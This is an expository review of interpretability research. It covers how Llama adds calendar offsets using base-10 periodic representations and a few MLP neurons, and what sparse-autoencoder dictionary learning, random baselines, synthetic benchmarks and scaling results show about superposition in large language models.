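In the decisive experiments, the researchers copied the result from one task into the other. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Across many such sums, the model was right about as often as when it answered month questions normally. Copying into questions about weekdays and hours worked less well, but still at least 40 percent of the time.

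In the other direction, they copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model's answer became 14. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as matches. The patched model never answered with a month.

This is strong evidence against rotation by twelfths. On a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so after such a rotation there would be no reason for 14 to appear. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, though both lead to March. The researchers had searched for the directions separately in each task, so nothing in the search favoured 14.

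The experiment also showed that when the model gave the wrong month, it had often added correctly and then failed to find the month. For example, twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. When the model got questions like this wrong, patching into a sum still produced the correct total, here 30, in 63 percent of cases.

#### The waves and the 28 neurons

Llama represents the total with waves whose periods suit base 10, not a calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read off waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and found the same waves in questions about months. The position on each circle is a remainder, so the August question works out like this:

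| Period | August (8) | Six | Total | Totals from 2 to 36 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The longest waves could identify 14 on their own if they were precise enough. The shorter waves make the result more precise, as extra circles do in the small networks.

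To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers set them to the values for a different total. In "four months after March", where the total is 7, setting them to 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". On average this worked for all the tasks, but only after the researchers made the waves ten times their normal size. Results also varied by question, with steering working well for "seven months after January" and largely failing for "three months after January". The researchers conclude that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override what happens later. Activations this large never occur in normal use, so this result is weaker evidence than the patching, which used activations at their natural size.

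Much of the work in layer 18 comes from just 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of its MLP. Feucht and colleagues picked them out because their outputs lie largely along the directions that carry the total. They measured the model's accuracy, in percent, with these neurons switched off, and with every other neuron in that MLP switched off:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
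|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

Without the selected neurons, the model still did much better than guessing, so it must have other ways to reach some answers. When only those neurons were left, most of the sums the model could no longer do involved two large numbers. The researchers chose the cut-off for selecting neurons by eye, and think it may have excluded some with long periods.

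The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group adds to the wave with the same period. Their gating also helps with the step that earlier studies could not isolate. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor of their product mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the offset. The clock algorithm needs products of this kind. For example, one factor of a period-5 neuron responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5. When both conditions hold, the total also leaves a remainder of 1. In plain sums, though, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers.

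Two other neurons respond to odd and even totals. One is active when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. Nikankin's team would call these heuristics. They are also the two halves of a wave with a period of 2, and switching off just these two shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. So both descriptions fit the same neurons in this model, which also has an intermediate total, as the clock account requires.

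#### What is still missing

Feucht and colleagues do not explain how 14 becomes "February". The later layers might subtract 12, or might have learned separately that 14 goes with February, 15 with March and so on. Either would fit the fall in accuracy as totals rise, since people seldom mention a thirtieth month. The how-actually explanation of "February" is therefore good up to the step that produces 14 and incomplete after it.

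They also warn that they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. The model might use a different method to answer "What month is four months before July?" Its accuracy also depended on wording. When the question asked for the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth, the model was right only 19 percent of the time.

The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays. If Monday were day 1, patching a weekday question into a sum should produce the matching total, but the results were 4 too high, as though Monday were day 5. Steering, however, worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. Switching off the 28 neurons does show that the model needs them for weekdays as well.

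### What the circle of months is for

Feucht's and Engels's results are compatible, because an intervention on the circle can succeed even though the model does not add on that circle. Engels and colleagues moved a month's point on the circle in early layers, at the word for the month, before the model had added anything. If Llama uses that point to identify August as month 8, moving it to November changes the sum from 8 + 6 to 11 + 6 and the answer from "February" to "May". Adding by rotating the point in twelfths of a turn would produce the same change.

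The circle that Engels's team found at layer 25 of Mistral may represent a finished result, since in Llama a circle for the answer appears after the sum is complete. However, neither team ran the patching between months and sums on Mistral, and it may well work differently. When Engels's team gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B plain modular sums such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, both did very badly, which suggests that neither had a general procedure for modular addition.

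It is also doubtful whether points between the days on such a circle mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved the activation for a weekday in small steps around its circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and rapidly in between, whereas they would have changed gradually if the circle worked like a dial. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern of seven stable points.

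Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation for Monday slightly towards Sunday, as it would if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days, with none in between.

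This does not by itself rule out rotation, because a network could round to the nearest day before or after rotating. But it fits a model that uses the circle to tell the seven days apart and does its arithmetic elsewhere. It also removes one reason to expect rotation, namely that a circle of days looks like a dial.

### A relative of the rotation

Llama represented the months on a circle and could have added by rotating around it in twelfths of a turn, but it did not add that way. In Verreault-Julien's terms, the rotation account was wrong only about the "because", the claim that rotation explains how Llama adds.

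Llama instead uses a closely related method. It places numbers on several circles, combines them with neurons that multiply, and gets the total from all the circles together, much as the small networks do. It is therefore fair to say that Llama adds by rotation to reach 14, provided the circles are those of base 10, but false to say that it rotates the months by half a turn. Only the false description predicts that November plus four should be as easy for the model as January plus four.

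How far this extends to other models is uncertain. The detailed results come from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, all released by 2024. Nikankin's team examined neurons in a model with 70 billion, and Fu's team read remainders from embeddings in models with up to 671 billion, but neither result shows how the larger models combine two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect other models to differ. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, splits numbers into single digits, so it needs extra steps to put them together, and models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also avoid the problem that made Llama fail, by writing "8 + 6 = 14" and "14 − 12 = 2" and then reading the month from that text.

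## What dictionary learning shows about superposition in large models

Researchers could look for addition inside Llama because they knew which numbers it had to combine. Superposition is harder to look for, because nobody has a list of a language model's features. Most of the evidence comes from dictionary learning, which tries to find the features and their directions together.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

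The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and store the activations of one layer. For each stored activation x, the autoencoder takes two steps:

1. It computes a list of numbers, f = ReLU(Ex + c), which is usually many times longer than x. Each position in the list is called a *latent*. Training sets the weights E and c.
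2. It rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training sets these directions, which together form the dictionary, and the constant b.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the stored activations:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and the researchers choose its strength, λ.

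The penalty also makes the latents' values too small. Suppose an activation has length 1 and points along one latent's direction, b is zero, and λ is 0.2. A perfect reconstruction, with f = 1, has a loss of 0.2. With f = 0.9, the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. A *TopK* autoencoder avoids this problem by having no penalty. It keeps a fixed number of the largest values, such as 32, and sets the rest to zero.

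Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what those passages have in common. They hope that each latent corresponds to one of the language model's own features, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because it rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. Many of the 512 neurons in its MLP were polysemantic, including one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and examined the one with 4,096 most closely.

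One of its latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron behaved this way. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent.

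To find out how typical such latents were, one of the researchers scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 percent.

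Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active, and it accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. The paper's abstract describes latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90 percent of the latents in very large autoencoders can stop activating, and that Gao's team reduced this to 7 percent.

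These results looked much like what the toy model of Elhage and colleagues would predict for a large network, with far more sparse features than dimensions and a separate direction for each feature. But Bricken's team said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely, but tests of their practical value have been disappointing. In a comparison reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and others (2025) found that a simple classifier trained directly on the activations detected concepts better on average than a method using latents, including when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and others (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning controlled a model's output better than latents did.

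Newer designs fix particular faults in earlier ones. Related methods apply sparse units to a layer's calculation as well as its activations. Anthropic used one of these methods to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and judged that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

A method can be disappointing in practice and still provide evidence of superposition. As with the circle of months, each finding's value as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the model did not use superposition.

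### Counting latents

The number of latents is weak evidence because the researchers choose it. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can return 4,096 directions whatever the layer contains. Some latents never activate, so the number of active ones depends partly on the layer, but it also depends on the dictionary's size and the training method. The Gemma Scope paper, which introduced a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, warns that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

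A dictionary can have more latents than a layer has dimensions even if the layer has no superposition. Suppose a layer has seven dimensions and represents three colours and four shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction of length 1. Its activation for a red square is the sum of the "red" and "square" directions, which has length √2. A dictionary with seven latents can rebuild this activation by setting two of them to 1, so the sum of latent values, which the loss penalises, is 2. A single latent for red squares can rebuild it with a value of about 1.41. A dictionary with 12 latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, therefore has a lower loss. All 12 are sparse and easy to describe, and they outnumber the dimensions, but the layer has only seven features, and the directions of those features don't overlap.

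Even random directions can have this advantage. Makelov and others considered data that formed two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, unless the sparsity penalty was very strong.

Dictionaries also give priority to the largest variations in the activations, which may have little effect on the model's output. In an experiment by Braun and others (2024), an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction, although changing the activations along that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents in that cluster.

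### Latents that split

As a dictionary grows, a single latent often splits into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 latents. They found three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. They conjectured that the model has a fixed set of true features, with similar ones packed closely together, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with a single latent.

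Splitting is not necessarily a sign of superposition, because the new latents may not correspond to separate features. For the layer with colours and shapes, a dictionary of seven latents would have one for "red", and a dictionary of twelve would split it into "red square", "red circle" and so on, although the layer had not changed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are basic units by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a first one's dictionary. Many latents in a large dictionary were combinations of latents from a smaller one, as "red square" would be a combination of "red" and "square". The team also moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Therefore, neither small nor large dictionaries give a definitive list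 of features that one could compare with the number of dimensions.

The sparsity penalty can also distort a latent through *absorption*. Chanin and others found a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction also carried the first-letter information. Using one latent in place of two lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, so the model was using the first-letter information in that latent.

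Defenders can point to splits that reveal something real. One of the three base64 latents seemed to follow no clear rule until Bricken's team noticed that it responded to strings that encode readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for. That makes it more likely that the model draws the distinction too, but it does not show that the distinction has its own overlapping direction, since the model could combine "base64" with "readable text" just as the layer in the example combines "red" with "square". Leask and colleagues also allow that dictionaries may be useful even if they do not find basic units, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

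### Readable latents from untrained networks

Perhaps the most persuasive early result was that people could understand the latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this depends on anything the language model has learned. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, in another they replaced all but the learned token embeddings, and a third was the model before training.

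The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated it too. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

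A random network can give readable latents because text is itself sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and random weights usually keep its activation distinct from those of other words. A latent can therefore detect that word, and the latent's description will be accurate.

Bricken's team had run a similar control, shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, and had reached a more favourable conclusion. The shuffled model produced many latents for single tokens, but the team could make little sense of the rest. Heap's team also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models. They found another difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models latents mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers.

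Autoencoders also find readable latents in the untrained, random network that Heap and colleagues used as a control, so such latents are poor evidence that a model has *learned* to store many features in overlapping directions. The control does not rule out a link between readable latents and superposition. A random network gives each of tens of thousands of tokens its own direction in a layer with at most a few thousand dimensions, so in a sense it already stores tokens in superposition. Heap and colleagues also do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in a trained network beyond what they find in a random one.

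#### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. Most of their results come from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. In one baseline the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another they could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In a third the encoder weights, which decide when a latent responds, stayed random. The main comparison came out as follows, on scales where 1 is perfect:

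| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One latent predicts a concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An edit in the last test might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

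The baselines are less random than these figures make them seem. In the ones that did best on reconstruction and editing, directions could move within the limit of 0.8, or about 37 degrees from where they started. A direction could therefore start at right angles to a target and reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. So learning the directions matters, but these tests are a poor measure of how much.

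Korznikov's team describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method. Stricter tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite a test on the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Researchers tried to change the model's choice by editing only a few latents, and they had much less success with a dictionary of fixed random directions than with trained ones.

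Chess provides another such test because the board state is known exactly. Karvonen and others (2024) trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best dictionaries scored 0.85, while dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01. Here the latents clearly reflected something the network had learned, but simple probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had missed some of it.

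### Nearly perpendicular directions

Superposition, as Elhage's team described it, requires directions that overlap only slightly. Finding such directions in a dictionary is weak evidence of superposition, because in a dictionary that large some directions must overlap, and most of the overlaps would be small by chance. Shi and colleagues give a bound showing that any 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions have a typical overlap (the root mean square of their cosines) of at least 0.041. Completely random directions have a typical overlap of 0.044.

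Departures from this pattern are more informative. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings had similar directions. The latents for base64 formed one tight cluster, and those for Arabic script formed another. Chance would not produce these clusters, but the model may give related features similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. Compound latents would also form clusters. In the layer with colours and shapes, "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share "red".

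### Steering

Bricken's team changed the values of latents to get evidence that interpretability scores cannot provide. An autoencoder trains only on activations, without any information about how the rest of the model uses them. The team argued that if changing a latent changes the output in a way that fits its description, the latent must reflect something about the model and not only about the text. When they fixed latents at high values, the model's text matched the latents' descriptions. Templeton's team reported the same kind of control over Claude 3 Sonnet.

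This is good evidence that later parts of a model respond to the direction, but little evidence about superposition, because steering would work just as well if all the model's features had perpendicular directions. It might even work better, since pushing on one feature would not disturb the others. Side effects would be better evidence of superposition, but only if researchers could show that they came from overlapping directions rather than from related concepts. For example, pushing a model towards "Christmas" should make "December" more likely with or without superposition.

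### What the dictionaries leave out

If a layer's activations were nothing but sparse sums of fixed directions, a large enough dictionary should be able to rebuild them almost perfectly. Real dictionaries do not. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variation with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives about 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. According to the formula, the share would never fall below 18.6 percent, although that limit lies beyond the sizes that the researchers tested.

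Shi and colleagues list several possible reasons. The dictionary may miss rare features, and the sparsity penalty makes values too small. Latents that each have a single direction are a poor fit for a circle of months, because the dictionary needs many of them to cover it. The activations may also contain a dense component that is not a sparse sum of anything. The first two explanations are compatible with superposition. The last two suggest that sparse features in separate directions are only part of what a layer contains. None of the four shows whether those features outnumber the layer's dimensions.

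It is also hard to tell how important the missing part is, because variation does not measure importance, as the 593 latents for a nearly useless direction illustrate. Bricken's team, whose own figure was 79 percent, expected a long tail of rare features that each improve the predictions only slightly, so the last few percent might require a very large number of them.

### When researchers know the features

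The tests so far examine what dictionaries would find without superposition. Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on data that certainly contained it. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time, and gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as found if its direction had a cosine above 0.8 with the direction of some latent.

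When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variation but found almost none of the features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK found 43 percent of the features, and the others found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

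This test is demanding because the features are packed into 100 dimensions, roughly as tightly as the classical result on sparse signals allows. That result, which Garg and colleagues use, requires dimensions in proportion to k log(n/k), here 20 × log 160, or about 101. But TopK found nearly all of the features in the first case, so the information was there, and the other designs reached a reasonable reconstruction without recovering it.

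In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built more realistic artificial data, in which features are correlated and some occur only when a more general one does. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They also found that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better features. One design, which selects its latents in several rounds, used the overlaps between the true directions to improve its reconstruction without learning those directions.

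Data with known true features can also be used to check the tests that score dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) included a perfect dictionary made of 4,096 of the true directions with exactly the right values. On one widely used score, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above it.

The features in all of this data are in superposition by design. A dictionary's failure to find clear features in a language model is therefore only weak evidence against superposition, and readable latents are likewise only weak evidence for it.

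### Neurons that share word pairs

Gurnee and others (2023), whose study Shi and colleagues review, looked for superposition without a dictionary. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time to detect more than 100 properties of text in Pythia models. In early layers, they looked for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to other pairs containing one of its words. They found several, but each also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activity of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word pairs.

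Each neuron responds to unrelated phrases, but only one phrase activates all three, as we would expect from a shared code. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition, but noted that they had not shown that the layer had more features than neurons. The same pattern could also appear if each neuron detected some finer property that that one phrase shares with the unrelated ones, or if the features were perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons.

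The team found neurons in the middle layers that each seemed to stand for a single property, such as French text, and tested them by ablation (switching them off). Ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently did not depend much on that neuron, perhaps because it spread the information over many others. That would be compatible with either superposition or simple duplication.

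### Does loss fall in proportion to width?

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests whether doubling a model's width halves the loss that comes from limited width. This should happen if the model stores all its features in overlapping directions and interference between them is the main source of error, because two random directions in a layer with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The toy networks in the strong regime, which represented every feature, followed this rule for a wide range of feature frequencies.

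For language models, the researchers treated the vocabulary's tokens as the features. In a set of open models, they found that the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would reduce this part of the loss by 47 percent, close to the predicted 50 percent.

A model that stored only its most common tokens should behave quite differently. Token frequencies in the data fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank, so the second most common token was about half as common as the first. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with those frequencies, and with m dimensions it handled the m most common tokens perfectly and ignored the rest. With 1,000 dimensions, the ignored tokens would make up about 34 percent of the text. With 2,000, they would make up 28 percent, a relative reduction of only 18 percent. The measured exponent is therefore evidence for superposition over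 this alternative, which predicts a clearly different exponent.

Other explanations are possible. Wider models usually have more layers, and the extra layers could also lower the loss. A different mechanism might produce an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers identified the strong regime from the weights of the final step, which turns activations into logits, and did not measure the intermediate layers.

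In that final step, unlike with a dictionary, nobody has to guess what the features are. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so the directions that raise the tokens' logits have to overlap, yet the model can still pick out particular tokens. But this is an easy case of superposition, because only one token comes next and the model never has to output several at once. Even in two dimensions, directions spread around a circle would let each of any number of tokens have the highest logit for some activation.

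### Storage, arrangement and computation

The evidence supports three claims about large models to very different degrees.

The weakest claim is that large models store some features in superposition. This is close to certain for tokens at the output, and the scaling result fits it. It is plausible but unproven for the concepts in the middle layers. A model with a few thousand dimensions can keep track of more than a few thousand things without superposition, by combining features. The layer with colours and shapes distinguishes twelve objects with seven perpendicular directions, and the number of combinations grows enormously with more dimensions. No dictionary has provided the evidence needed to establish the claim, which is a set of features that outnumber the layer's dimensions, that are not combinations of one another, and that the model uses separately.

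The evidence mostly counts against a second claim, that large models arrange their features as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues does, in small groups such as pairs and pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others. Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the toy network, concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than the toy network suggested. They attributed this to features that are strongly correlated and have similar effects on the output. The clusters in their dictionaries look more like the arrangement that Prieto's team found when they trained on real word frequencies.

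The strongest claim is that large models compute with features stored this way, so that a layer calculates more functions than it has neurons. The dictionary with 4,096 latents seems to support this, because it describes the outputs of 512 neurons after their non-linear step. If its latents were separate features that the MLP had computed, those 512 neurons would have computed thousands of functions. But the researchers chose the number of latents, and some latents may be compounds or may repeat information that the MLP received from earlier steps. The word pairs in early layers are more specific evidence, since a network has to combine two tokens to recognise a pair, and several shared neurons seem to do this together. However, the study did not measure how many pairs a layer recognises, and a count of readable pairs would not be enough, since even random networks can make every pair of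 features readable. Researchers would have to show that later layers depend on more of these word pairs than the early layer has neurons.
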